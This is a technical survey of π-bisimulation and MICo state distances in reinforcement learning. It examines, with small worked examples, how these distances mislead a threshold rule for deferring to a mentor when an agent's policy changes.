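# Policy-dependent state distances (π-bisimulation and MICo) when the policy changes

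## State distances and the decision to defer

A state distance is a number that measures how alike two situations are for an agent acting in them. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, uses such distances to apply what the agent learned in situations it has met to situations it has not. Behavioural distances compare the rewards the agent collects and where its actions lead, rather than what the situations look like. The π-bisimulation metric and the MICo distance are behavioural distances for an agent that follows one fixed rule of behaviour, written π.

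Such a distance could also help an agent decide when to ask for help from a mentor, a supervisor who can take over a decision. The agent should ask when its current state is unfamiliar, and the distance to the nearest familiar state measures how unfamiliar it is. But an agent's policy changes as it learns, and a distance computed for the old policy may be a poor guide to the new one.

### Policies and values

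The standard model of such an agent's task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(x, a) for taking action a in state x, a probability distribution P(·|x, a) over the next state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γ^n. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

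A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its value function V^π(x) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in x and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(x, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards:

Q^π(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ · (expected V^π of the next state)

Averaging Q^π(x, a) over the actions that π chooses in x gives V^π(x). The optimal value, V*(x), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from x.

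The following problem has four states and two actions, with γ = 0.9. The agent knows state s well, while state t is new to it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | wait | 0.5 | s |
| s | press | 0.5 | G |
| t | wait | 0.5 | t |
| t | press | 0.5 | H |
| G | either | 1 | G |
| H | either | 0 | H |

The three relevant policies are always wait, always press, and press with probability ε (waiting otherwise). Under always wait, the agent collects 0.5 forever in both states, so V(s) = V(t) = 5. Under always press, the agent in s collects 0.5 and then the value of G, so V(s) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. In t it collects 0.5 and then nothing, so V(t) = 0.5.

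Agents rarely keep one policy. In policy iteration, the agent computes the values of its current policy and then switches in every state to the greedy action, the one with the highest Q^π(x, a). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. Taking one greedy action and then following the old policy is worth at least as much as following the old policy from the start. The same is true at every later step, so replacing the old policy one step at a time never lowers the value.

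That guarantee assumes correct action values. Under the always-wait policy, waiting is worth 5 in both states, while pressing is worth 9.5 in s and 0.5 in t, so the correct greedy policy presses in s and waits in t. But an agent that has never pressed in t has no data to estimate the 0.5. If it has learned what pressing does in s and treats t as another s, it will assign 9.5 to pressing in t, switch to always pressing, and lose nine tenths of its value in t without being able to recover it.

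### Distances between states and between distributions

A metric assigns to each pair of points a non-negative number d(x, y) that is zero exactly when x and y are the same point. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A pseudometric has the same properties, except that two different points may be at distance zero.

That relaxation is useful for states. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describes a grid world joined to a copy of itself, where each move has an even chance of landing the agent in the other copy. The copy doubles the number of states but adds nothing to the problem, so a sensible distance between each cell and its double is zero. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, describe two extremes. A metric that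 isolates every state allows no transfer of knowledge, while one that puts all states at distance zero makes transfer easy but reduces accuracy. Behavioural distances are meant to fall between these extremes.

Because actions can have random outcomes, we need a distance between probability distributions over states as well as between the states themselves. The usual tool is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs the outcomes of two distributions while leaving each distribution unchanged. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest expected distance between paired outcomes over all couplings. It is also the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability mass, where work is mass times distance.

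Suppose the only outcomes are G and H, which are 10 apart. Distribution P gives G probability 0.7 and H probability 0.3, while distribution Q gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The best coupling pairs G with G as often as possible (0.4) and H with H as often as possible (0.3). The remaining 0.3 has to pair G with H, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Drawing the two outcomes independently is also a valid coupling, but it produces a mismatch with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which gives a larger expected distance of 5.4.

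When each distribution has a single certain outcome, there is nothing to optimise, and the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two outcomes, as Castro shows for deterministic problems. In the four-state problem every action has a certain outcome, so couplings matter only under the policy that presses with probability ε, where the agent's choice is random. The Wasserstein distance appears in older literature as the Kantorovich metric or the earth mover's distance, and *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) lists seven alternative names.

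### The bisimulation metric

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. This definition is recursive, and bisimilarity is the largest relation that satisfies it.

As a working tool it is brittle. Two states are either bisimilar or not, and a tiny error in one estimated probability can separate states that are for all practical purposes the same. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a pseudometric, the bisimulation metric d~. In the scaling now common it satisfies

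d~(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a)) ]

where W is the Wasserstein distance computed with d~ itself as the distance between next states. For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted difference in what follows, always comparing actions with the same label. It then keeps the worst case. States at distance zero are exactly the bisimilar ones.

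Since d~ appears on both sides of the equation, one computes it by starting with zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each application shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the values converge to a single solution. For G and H, whose rewards differ by 1 at every step, the successive values are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10.

The result that made the metric important is a bound on optimal values:

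|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d~(x, y)

We can prove the bound by computing V* in rounds too, starting from zero, where the bound is trivially true. In each round, the gap in value between x and y is at most the largest gap, over actions, in reward plus γ times expected future value. If the values of any two next states differ by no more than their distance, the gap in expected future value is at most the Wasserstein distance, because a coupling pairs off the next states and each pair contributes at most its own distance. The bound therefore holds after every round. It is exact for G and H, whose optimal values are 10 and 0.

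Papers scale the distance differently, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, so any threshold on it depends on the scaling. Ferns and colleagues weighted the reward term by c_R and the transition term by c_T, with 1 − γ and γ as the natural choice. The common choice today is 1 and γ, according to *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025). With γ = 0.9, a distance of 1 in today's scaling is 0.1 in the original one. For general weights, the bound is c_R · |V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d~(x, y), and *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) states that c_T must be at least γ for it to hold.

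The bound applies only to optimal values. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner et al., 2021) gives a small counterexample in which the values of two states under another policy differ by more than the bound from d~.

### The familiarity score and the threshold rule

Deference means handing the current decision to the mentor instead of acting. To decide when to defer, let D be the set of states in the agent's experience. The familiarity score of a state x is its distance to the nearest member of D:

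score(x) = min over x′ in D of d(x, x′)

A low score means x is familiar. The simplest rule is to defer if the score exceeds a threshold τ and act otherwise.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm built on this rule in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent works out which action it would take, then finds the nearest state in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. The agent asks if that state is further away than the threshold, or if no such state exists, in which case the distance counts as infinite. So the score can apply to a state alone or to a state together with a proposed action, and the two versions can give different answers about whether to ask.

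An agent needs some outside help in problems of this kind. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, for an agent that can learn only by trying things, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". The later paper illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action brings high reward forever, another brings low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent in advance which is which. In the four-state problem, the same action, press, leads to heaven from s and to hell from t, so trying press in s gives the agent real evidence about the action, but that evidence is misleading in t.

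The threshold rule depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent in x copies the action that the mentor chose in x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice in x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. The rule is therefore justified only for distances that satisfy this bound. If the mentor presses in s and waits in t, an agent in t that copies the press from s gets a value of 0.5 instead of 5, a loss of 4.5. A distance of zero between s and t would then violate the assumption for any L.

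Their distance is the Euclidean distance between numerical descriptions of states, and it does not depend on a policy. But the rule works with any distance, and a behavioural distance has the advantage of being in units of reward. If the nearest known state lies within τ under d~, the optimal value of the new state is within τ of the known state's optimal value, which the agent may already have estimated. A Euclidean distance between descriptions gives no such bound unless L is known.

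### One policy for the score, another for the decision

In practice, researchers often replace d~ with a behavioural distance for one policy, which considers the actions that policy takes instead of the worst case over all actions. Castro introduced the π-bisimulation metric partly because d~ can be needlessly pessimistic. He argued that if the policy never chooses the action that most separates two states, "we should not include it in the computation". *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), for example, applies such a distance to exploration.

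Castro's argument is sound for describing how a policy behaves. It is much less convincing for deciding whether to defer, because the agent may be considering an action that its present policy never chooses. The evaluated policy is the one under which the agent computes the distance, and the candidate policy is the changed one it is about to adopt. Kemertas and Jepson study a form of policy iteration that approximates a new distance for each new policy, so the distance is updated along with the policy from one round to the next. But the agent decides to adopt the candidate policy, or to try an unfamiliar action once, before it has evaluated the candidate policy.

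In the four-state problem, suppose the evaluated policy is to always wait and the candidate policy is to always press. While the agent waits, s and t produce the same reward at every step and never lead anywhere else, so a distance that compares only what happens under waiting cannot distinguish them. As a result, t is scored as familiar, and the agent presses instead of deferring. This is false familiarity, meaning a low score in a state where the candidate policy would perform very differently than in the known state nearby.

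The reverse error, false novelty, arises when the distance is computed for always press but the agent now intends to wait. The values of s and t differ by 9 under always press, so the distance keeps the states far apart, although the agent would do equally well in both by waiting. False novelty leads the agent to ask the mentor an unnecessary question, whereas false familiarity, in this problem, puts the agent in H permanently.

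## Distances defined for one fixed policy

When an agent follows a fixed policy π, it no longer chooses anything. Each state then has one expected reward and one distribution over next states:

r^π(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) · R(x, a)

P^π(·|x) = Σ_a π(a|x) · P(·|x, a)

Here π(a|x) is the probability that π takes action a in state x. These two quantities describe a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state at random without any decisions. The π-bisimulation metric and MICo both measure how differently this chain behaves when it starts from each of two states.

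### The two definitions

The π-bisimulation metric d^π is the solution of

d^π(x, y) = |r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ · W(P^π(·|x), P^π(·|y))

where W is the Wasserstein distance computed with d^π itself as the distance between next states. The equation has the same shape as the one for the bisimulation metric d~, but the rewards and next states are now those that π produces, and the maximum over actions has gone.

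MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", keeps the reward term and simplifies the second one:

U^π(x, y) = |r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ · E[U^π(x′, y′)]

Here E denotes an expected value, and x′ and y′ are independent draws from P^π(·|x) and P^π(·|y). The Wasserstein distance uses the coupling that minimises the expected distance between the next states, while MICo always uses the independent coupling. Both definitions average rewards over actions before subtracting them, so a state where π earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same reward term as a state where it earns 0.5 for certain.

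Under the always-wait policy, s and t both pay 0.5 and both lead back to themselves. The equation for d^π becomes

d^π(s, t) = |0.5 − 0.5| + 0.9 · d^π(s, t)

and its only solution is d^π(s, t) = 0. The equation for U^π is identical, so U^π(s, t) = 0 as well. The two distances always agree when the policy and the transitions are deterministic, as Kastner (2022), in *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning*, points out, because two certain outcomes can be paired in only one way.

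### What dropping the maximum changes

That zero is what Castro's argument against the maximum calls for: only pressing separates s from t, and the always-wait policy never presses.

Castro's second reason is that d~ matches actions by name, but the same name can mean different things in different states. In his example, two states both have value 10K, for some reward K, but the best action is a in one and b in the other, and d~ puts them 10K apart. Under a policy that takes the best action in each state, d^π between them is zero, because the policy collects K at every step from either one.

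He also conceded that worst-case comparison is desirable for some purposes, and gave the example of guaranteeing safe behaviour. Deciding when to defer to a mentor is one such purpose.

Kastner notes that two states can be at distance zero under either d^π or d~ without being at distance zero under the other, so d^π is not simply a more lenient d~. The states s and t are at distance zero under d^π but not under d~. The reverse can happen if we add to the four-state problem an exact copy of s, where waiting keeps the agent in the copy and pressing leads to G. Every action does the same thing in s and its copy, so d~ between them is zero. But if π waits in s and presses in the copy, their values are 5 and 9.5, and d^π between them is 4.5.

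### Why each equation has exactly one solution

Both definitions are circular, since the distance appears on both sides. They still determine a single distance, which we can show by treating the right-hand side as an operator that takes any provisional table of distances and returns a new one. We apply this operator to two different tables and write m for the largest gap between corresponding entries of those tables.

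For MICo, the reward terms are the same in both cases and cancel, leaving γ times an average of gaps between the two tables. This average cannot exceed the largest gap, m, so the new tables differ by at most γm.

For d^π, Kemertas and Jepson add a step to handle the search for the best coupling. If the coupling that is best under one table is used with the other, the distance between each pair of outcomes changes by at most m, so the expected distance rises by at most m. Switching to the coupling that is best under the other table can only lower it. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the Wasserstein distance changes by at most m. After discounting, the new tables again differ by at most γm.

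An operator that shrinks every gap by a fixed factor is a contraction. It cannot have two different solutions, because it would leave both unchanged instead of shrinking the gap between them. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications cut the error at least a hundredfold. Castro's proof used a different theorem, which guarantees only that a smallest solution exists, and the contraction argument shows that there is no other.

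### The bound on values

The main guarantee for both distances is that they limit how far apart two states can be in value under π:

|V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ d^π(x, y) ≤ U^π(x, y)

The proof goes in rounds, like the one for d~. If the bound holds after one round, the gap in value between x and y in the next round is at most

|r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ · |E[V(x′)] − E[V(y′)]|

As before, for any coupling of the next states, the second term is at most γ times the expected distance between the paired states. The coupling that minimizes this expected distance turns the expression into the update for d^π, and the independent coupling turns it into the update for U^π, so the bound still holds after the round in both cases. The inequality d^π ≤ U^π holds because the minimum expected distance over all couplings is never larger than the expected distance under the independent one.

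Under the policy that presses with probability ε = 0.1, the value of s satisfies V(s) = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(s) + 0.1 × 10), which gives 7.37, while V(G) is 10. Both distances between s and G are 0.5 / 0.19 = 2.63, which is exactly the difference in value.

### Two runs as a single process

Because MICo involves no search for a coupling, it is an ordinary value function in disguise. Castro and colleagues construct a process, the lifted process, whose states are pairs (x, y) of the original states. The two members of a pair move independently, each following π, and the reward for being at (x, y) is |r^π(x) − r^π(y)|. The equation for the value of a pair in this process is the MICo equation, so

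U^π(x, y) = Σ_n γ^n · E|r^π(x_n) − r^π(y_n)|

where x_n and y_n are the states that two independent runs of π, one from x and one from y, have reached after n steps. In other words, U^π is the expected discounted total of the reward gaps between the two runs.

This lets an agent learn U^π from experience, without knowing any transition probabilities. Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to estimate a value function from observed steps. It moves the current estimate a little towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For the lifted process, the agent takes one observed step from x to x′ with reward r and another from y to y′ with reward q, and updates

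U(x, y) ← (1 − α) · U(x, y) + α · (|r − q| + γ · U(x′, y′))

where α is a small step size. Two separately observed next states are already an independent pair, which is just what the definition of MICo requires. Castro and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to U^π with probability 1 if the steps come from π, the agent updates every pair infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

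The same trick does not work for the Wasserstein distance, because the best coupling depends on both full distributions, and one observed next state from each is not enough to determine it. Estimates of d~ from sampled transitions are therefore generally biased. Castro proved that a sampling method for d~ and d^π converges, but only for deterministic transitions, where no coupling needs to be found.

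The convergence proof for MICo assumes that the reward depends only on the state. The four-state problem meets this condition because waiting and pressing give the same reward. The update uses the gap between two observed rewards. When rewards are random, the average of these gaps is larger than the gap between the average rewards, and Kastner proves that the update then converges to a different, larger distance. Consider a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its distance to itself under U^π is 0, because the expected reward never varies. But two independent observed rewards differ by 1 on average, so with γ = 0.9 the learned distance from this state to itself is 10. An agent that used the learned distance as a familiarity score would keep treating the state as unfamiliar however often it visited.

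### What the distances cost to compute

If the model is known, one can compute any of these distances by applying its operator repeatedly. Each application for d~ requires solving a Wasserstein problem for every pair of states and every action, and each problem takes about n³ operations in practice, where n is the number of states. Each application for d^π requires solving only one such problem per pair of states. MICo requires no Wasserstein problems, only an average over n² pairs of next states for each of the n² pairs of states.

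| Distance | Work per round | With 100 states and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| d~ | n⁵ · k | 10¹¹ |
| d^π | n⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| U^π | n⁴ | 10⁸ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Castro's earlier paper gives a figure for d~ that is lower by a factor of n, but solving n² · k problems at n³ operations each gives the n⁵ · k in the table, which Kemertas and Jepson also use. The MICo figure is higher than it needs to be, because all the averages in a round can be computed with two multiplications of n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations.

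### One family with two ends

Kemertas and Jepson use Sinkhorn distances to cover the range between the best coupling and the independent coupling. A Sinkhorn distance uses the best coupling among those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the independent coupling, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, is at most 1/ζ, where ζ is a parameter the user chooses. When ζ is small enough, every coupling qualifies and the result is the Wasserstein distance. As ζ grows without limit, the allowed couplings shrink to the independent one, and the result approaches the expected distance that MICo uses.

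The two earlier distributions over G and H, which are 10 apart, have a Wasserstein distance of 3 and an expected distance of 5.4 under independent draws. The best coupling has a divergence of 0.195 from the independent one, so it qualifies for ζ up to about 5.1, and the Sinkhorn distance there is 3. The distance rises to 4.2 at ζ of about 26 and approaches 5.4 as ζ increases further.

Replacing W with a Sinkhorn distance in the definition of d^π gives a state distance for each ζ, ranging from d^π to U^π. The contraction argument doesn't depend on which couplings are available, so it works for all of these distances. The value bound also holds for all of them, since each is at least as large as d^π. The practical advantage is speed, because a standard algorithm computes a close relative of the Sinkhorn distance in about n² log n operations per pair of states, while the Wasserstein distance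 takes n³ log n in the worst case.

Kemertas and Jepson tested a range of settings on a problem with 200 states that fall into 20 groups of equivalent states. The agent's policy improved at almost the same rate in every setting. But as they moved towards the MICo end of the range, the distance approximated differences in value less closely, and a fixed threshold split the states into more groups than necessary. With the same shift, an agent that defers to its mentor when the distance exceeds a fixed threshold would ask more questions.

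### Self-distance

Because MICo uses the independent coupling, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Two independent runs from the same state may reach different states, and MICo includes the reward differences that follow. Castro and colleagues call MICo a diffuse metric, meaning a distance that is non-negative and symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but need not be zero between a point and itself. They call U^π(x, x) the self-distance of x. Under the metric d^π, every state is at distance zero from itself, because the best coupling of a distribution with itself pairs every outcome with itself.

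For the policy that presses with probability 0.1, two independent runs from s both stay in s with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18 exactly one of them moves to G, and with probability 0.01 both do. The self-distance therefore satisfies

U^π(s, s) = 0.9 × (0.81 × U^π(s, s) + 0.18 × 2.63 + 0.01 × 0)

which gives about 1.57. Under always wait or always press, the two runs never part and the self-distance is 0.

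This matters for deference because the agent can end up asking for help in a state it knows well. Suppose s is the only state in its experience and the threshold is 1. Under always wait, the familiarity score of s is 0, so the agent acts. If it starts to press one time in ten, the score rises to 1.57 and it asks for help. If it then switches to always pressing, the score falls back to 0. The score changes only because the randomness of the policy changes, since the agent's data stays the same throughout.

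The self-distance first rises and then falls as that randomness increases. It is 0.69 for ε = 0.01, peaks at about 1.6 near ε = 0.07, and falls to 0.53 for ε = 0.5. The two runs rarely diverge when pressing is rare. If pressing is common, both soon reach G, and the gap between them closes.

More experience does not solve the problem. By the triangle inequality, the distance from s to any state y and back is at least the self-distance, so U^π(s, s) ≤ 2 · U^π(s, y). With a self-distance of 1.57, no state can be closer to s than 0.79. If the threshold is below that, the agent will defer in s for as long as it keeps this policy.

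Under MICo, the familiar state nearest to a given state may not be that state itself. In Kastner's example, a point drawn at random between 0 and 1 is on average 1/3 away from a second such point, but only 1/4 away from the fixed point 1/2. Similarly, a state with random consequences can be closer to a predictable state with middling consequences than to itself. An agent that looks up its nearest experience may therefore retrieve a different state, even when it has visited the current state many times.

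### When the self-distance is zero

A state has zero self-distance if the chain that starts from it is deterministic, because two runs from it visit the same states and receive the same rewards. Castro and colleagues also state the converse, but it is false. Suppose that G gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and the agent still pressed with probability 0.1. The chain from s would be as random as before, but both runs would receive 0.5 at every step, so the self-distance would be 0.

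The formula for U^π as a sum of reward gaps gives the correct condition. The self-distance of x is zero exactly when, for every number of steps n, all the states that the chain can reach from x in n steps have the same expected reward under π. Self-distance therefore measures how much chance affects the expected rewards along the way. The problem with the familiarity score is somewhat less common than the original claim implies, but just as serious where it occurs, because the random steps that raise the score are the ones that affect reward.

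### The reduced MICo distance

An obvious repair is to subtract the self-distances. Castro and colleagues define the reduced MICo distance as

ΠU^π(x, y) = U^π(x, y) − ½ · U^π(x, x) − ½ · U^π(y, y)

The reduced distance was needed because neural networks represent states as vectors, and a vector is always at distance zero from itself. Under the reduced distance, every state is also at distance zero from itself, however randomly the agent acts.

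The cost is the value bound. Castro and colleagues give a counterexample with two states and a single action. State x pays 1 and then leads to x or y with equal probability, while y pays 0 and leads only to itself. With γ = 0.9:

- The values are V(x) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.82 and V(y) = 0.
- The MICo distance U(x, y) is also about 1.82, so the ordinary bound holds exactly.
- The self-distances are U(x, x) ≈ 1.06 and U(y, y) = 0.
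- The reduced distance is 1.82 − 0.53 ≈ 1.29, well below the difference in value.

The same failure occurs in the four-state problem. With ε = 0.1, the reduced distance between s and G is about 1.85, but their values differ by 2.63.

Kastner computed the distances on randomly generated problems with 2 to 20 states, using 100 random policies for each. On average, the reduced distance was closer to the true difference in value than U^π or d^π was. This is encouraging for learning good representations, where an occasional error does little harm, but it is weaker evidence for a deference rule because the distance can be accurate on average and still be too small for some pairs of states.

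In *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) proved that the reduced distance equals a squared distance between points in a suitable vector space, so it is never negative. They also aimed to restore the value bound by adding a correction for random rewards. For each n, the correction includes the expected reward gap between two runs that share their first n steps, measured one step after they separate.

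As stated, however, this correction is too small. In the two-state counterexample it is about 0.45, which raises the total to 1.74, below the 1.82 it should cover. It leaves out the gaps that build up after the runs have been apart for more than one step. The simpler version, which uses the variance of the next state's reward, has the same weakness, because that variance can be zero everywhere even when a random step leads to very different rewards further on. Adding back half of each self-distance always works, but this just restores the original U^π.

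U^π keeps the value bound, but the distance from a state to itself can be nonzero, so an agent that uses it may treat well-known states as unfamiliar. ΠU^π avoids that problem, but the agent can no longer infer from a low score that two states have similar values. Only d^π has both a zero self-distance and the value bound, but computing it requires knowing or estimating the transition probabilities and solving a Wasserstein problem for every pair of states.

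## What a small distance under one policy leaves open

Even if an agent has computed d^π exactly and finds that a new state t is at distance 0 from a well-known state s, it can still make a disastrous decision in t. The distance describes only what happens under π, and the agent may be about to depart from π.

### The argument for acting without help

The case for using such a distance as a familiarity score has four steps:

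1. Under π, t is close to s.
2. The agent knows s well.
3. So t is familiar.
4. So the agent may act in t without help.

In the four-state problem, with always wait as the evaluated policy, the first two steps are true. The third is true in a limited sense. By the value bound, waiting is worth as much in t as in s, and the agent knows from s that this value is 5, so it can predict how waiting will turn out in t. This doesn't mean that waiting is a good choice there, since two states where π does equally badly can also be at distance 0.

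The fourth step follows only if the agent goes on to do what π does. If it presses instead, the relevant distance is the one for always press:

d(s, t) = |0.5 − 0.5| + 0.9 · d(G, H) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

So the same two states are at distance 0 under one policy and 9 under the other, and MICo gives the same two distances. The first three steps would still be true if pressing in t led to G, so they cannot support a conclusion about pressing.

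The fourth step has a second gap. A small d^π concerns what happens when the agent follows π in t, not when it copies into t the action that π takes in s. The threshold rule that Plaut and colleagues analyse does copy an action from the nearest known state. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) shows how copying can fail even when π is the optimal policy. In its simple test game, an agent runs to the right and must jump at a precise distance from an obstacle, whose position varies between versions. Two states from different versions that are equally far from the start are at distance 0 under the optimal policy, because it collects the same rewards from both. But the right moment to jump is different, so an agent that copies its timing from one version to the other hits the obstacle.

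Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on performance by training agents on 18 versions of the game and testing them on 268 others. With one arrangement of the training versions, an agent that used only a standard image-augmentation method solved 50.7% of the test versions. Adding a representation based on this distance lowered the figure to 41.4%, and a training method meant to enforce the distances more strictly lowered it to 23.1%. When the stricter method used a distance that compares optimal actions instead of rewards, the figure rose to 87.0%. These results suggest that the distance itself was the problem, rather than a poor approximation of it.

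### The opposite error

The distance can also be large when the candidate policy would do equally well in both states. Add two states, u and v, to the problem:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | wait | 1 | u |
| u | press | 0.5 | G |
| v | wait | 0 | v |
| v | press | 0.5 | G |

Under always wait, the rewards differ by 1 at every step, so d(u, v) = 1 + 0.9 · d(u, v), which gives 10. Under always press, both states give a reward of 0.5 and lead to G, so the distance is 0. If the agent knows u and now intends to press, but still evaluates distances under always wait, it will treat v as completely unfamiliar, although pressing has a value of 9.5 in both states.

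The two pairs of states compare as follows:

| Pair | Distance under always wait | Distance under always press | Bisimulation metric d~ | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| u and v | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

The second row illustrates a problem that Liao, Zhang and Yu (2023) describe in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A suboptimal policy can put two states far apart even though their optimal values are nearly equal, here 10 and 9.5. An agent that builds its representation of states from such distances then learns its next policy from a distorted representation. Liao and colleagues warn that this can slow learning or trap the agent in a poor policy.

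They compared agents on eight simulated control tasks. Adding MICo to a standard learning algorithm brought no clear improvement, and two agents based on d^π mostly did worse than the plain algorithm. These results are consistent with their complaint but don't establish it, since the agents based on d^π also had to learn a model of the environment, which is difficult in itself. Removing the policy from the definition doesn't always help either. The metric d~ doesn't depend on the policy, but it also puts u and v 10 apart, because waiting is the worst case.

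States that are far apart can have similar values even under π itself. Suppose π collects rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … from one state and 0, 1, 0, 1, … from another. The rewards differ by 1 at every step, so the distance is 10, but the values are 5.26 and 4.74. The distance is an upper bound on the difference in value, so it guarantees similar values only when it is small. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* gives agents a bonus for moving towards states that are distant in this sense, because such states may differ substantially in value. That is a reasonable heuristic for exploration, but an agent that uses the distance to decide when to defer to a mentor will ask some unnecessary questions even if the policy never changes.

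### Three ways for an action to be new

The seriousness of the faulty fourth step depends on what the agent has already tried. An agent that has always waited and now plans to press may be in any of three situations.

If the agent has pressed before in both s and t, perhaps under an earlier policy, it can learn from its data that pressing leads to G from s and to H from t. The distance of 0 is then only out of date. Before adopting the candidate policy, the agent can compute the distance under it, get 9, and defer. Castro and colleagues note that MICo is compatible with off-policy corrections, which estimate the results of one policy from data collected under another. A common correction weights each observed step by the candidate policy's probability for the action divided by that of the behaviour policy, the one used to collect the data. If the agent used to press one time in ten and would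 always press under the candidate policy, each observed press counts ten times. The correction fails if the agent never pressed under the behaviour policy, because there are no presses to reweight.

**The agent has pressed in s but never in t.** Its data then can't determine the value of pressing in t. Two versions of the problem could differ only in whether pressing in t leads to H or to G. The agent's data and its distance under always wait would be the same in both versions, but pressing in t would be worth 0.5 in the first and 9.5 in the second. Any estimate computed from the data would also be the same in both, so it would be wrong in at least one.

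A worst-case distance has the same problem if the agent has to estimate it from experience. Castro's sampling method for d~ starts with every distance at zero and raises an estimate only when a pair of observed transitions, with the same action in both states, implies a larger one. His proof of convergence assumes that every possible pair of transitions has some chance of being sampled. An agent that never presses in t never observes a pair of transitions for pressing in both states, so its estimate of d~(s, t) stays at 0, although the true distance is 9.

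**The agent has never pressed anywhere.** In the previous case the agent had misleading evidence about pressing. Here it has none, and the value it assigns to pressing comes from its initial settings or from how it generalises across actions. The danger now extends to familiar states. The agent may have waited in s a million times, so that the score of s is 0 under d^π, and still have no evidence about what pressing there would do. The score of s is also 0 under d~, as under any metric. However well the agent knows the distances, a score for states alone therefore cannot detect an action that is new everywhere, and a score for the state and action together is needed.

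The same two cases arise for u and v. If the agent has pressed in both, the large distance under always wait leads it to ask a question it could have answered from its own data. If it has never pressed in v, asking is sensible, but not because of the distance of 10, which comes from waiting.

### When the policy earns the same everywhere

An extreme form of false familiarity arises when π earns almost the same reward in every state. Let Δ be the largest difference in expected one-step reward under π between any two states. Since U^π is the discounted sum of the reward gaps between two runs, and no gap exceeds Δ,

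d^π(x, y) ≤ U^π(x, y) ≤ Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, derived this bound for d^π, and Liao and colleagues extended it to MICo. Both groups note that early in training, in a task where rewards are rare, a poor policy may earn no reward in any state, which makes Δ and the distance between any two states 0.

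We can reproduce this by changing the original four-state problem so that the reward for waiting is 0 in every state, while the rewards for pressing stay the same. Under the always-wait policy, all four states are then at distance 0 from one another. This includes G and H, although an agent that presses forever earns 10 in one and nothing in the other. Once the agent has seen any one of the four states, its familiarity score is 0 in all of them, so it never asks for help.

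This can happen even when the rewards aren't equal. No familiarity score can exceed Δ / (1 − γ), so an agent whose threshold τ is at least that large will never defer to the mentor. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the agent never defers if the rewards under π differ by at most 0.1. A beginner's policy can easily meet that condition in a task with rare rewards, even though beginners need a mentor most.

The bound limits the largest distance, and the average distance behaves in the same way. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that if transitions are deterministic and the distribution of states the agent visits has stopped changing, the average distance between two states drawn from that distribution is exactly their average reward gap divided by 1 − γ. In their experiment on a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the ratio of the two averages converged to the predicted value during training.

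The collapse is mathematically certain, but their experiments do not isolate its practical effect, so they are weaker evidence that it stops agents from learning. On the pole-balancing task, the agent based on d^π failed and one without such a distance succeeded, but the failed agent's learned distances had grown out of control instead of shrinking to zero. On a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, every agent failed unless it received an extra reward for exploring, including the one that used no distance.

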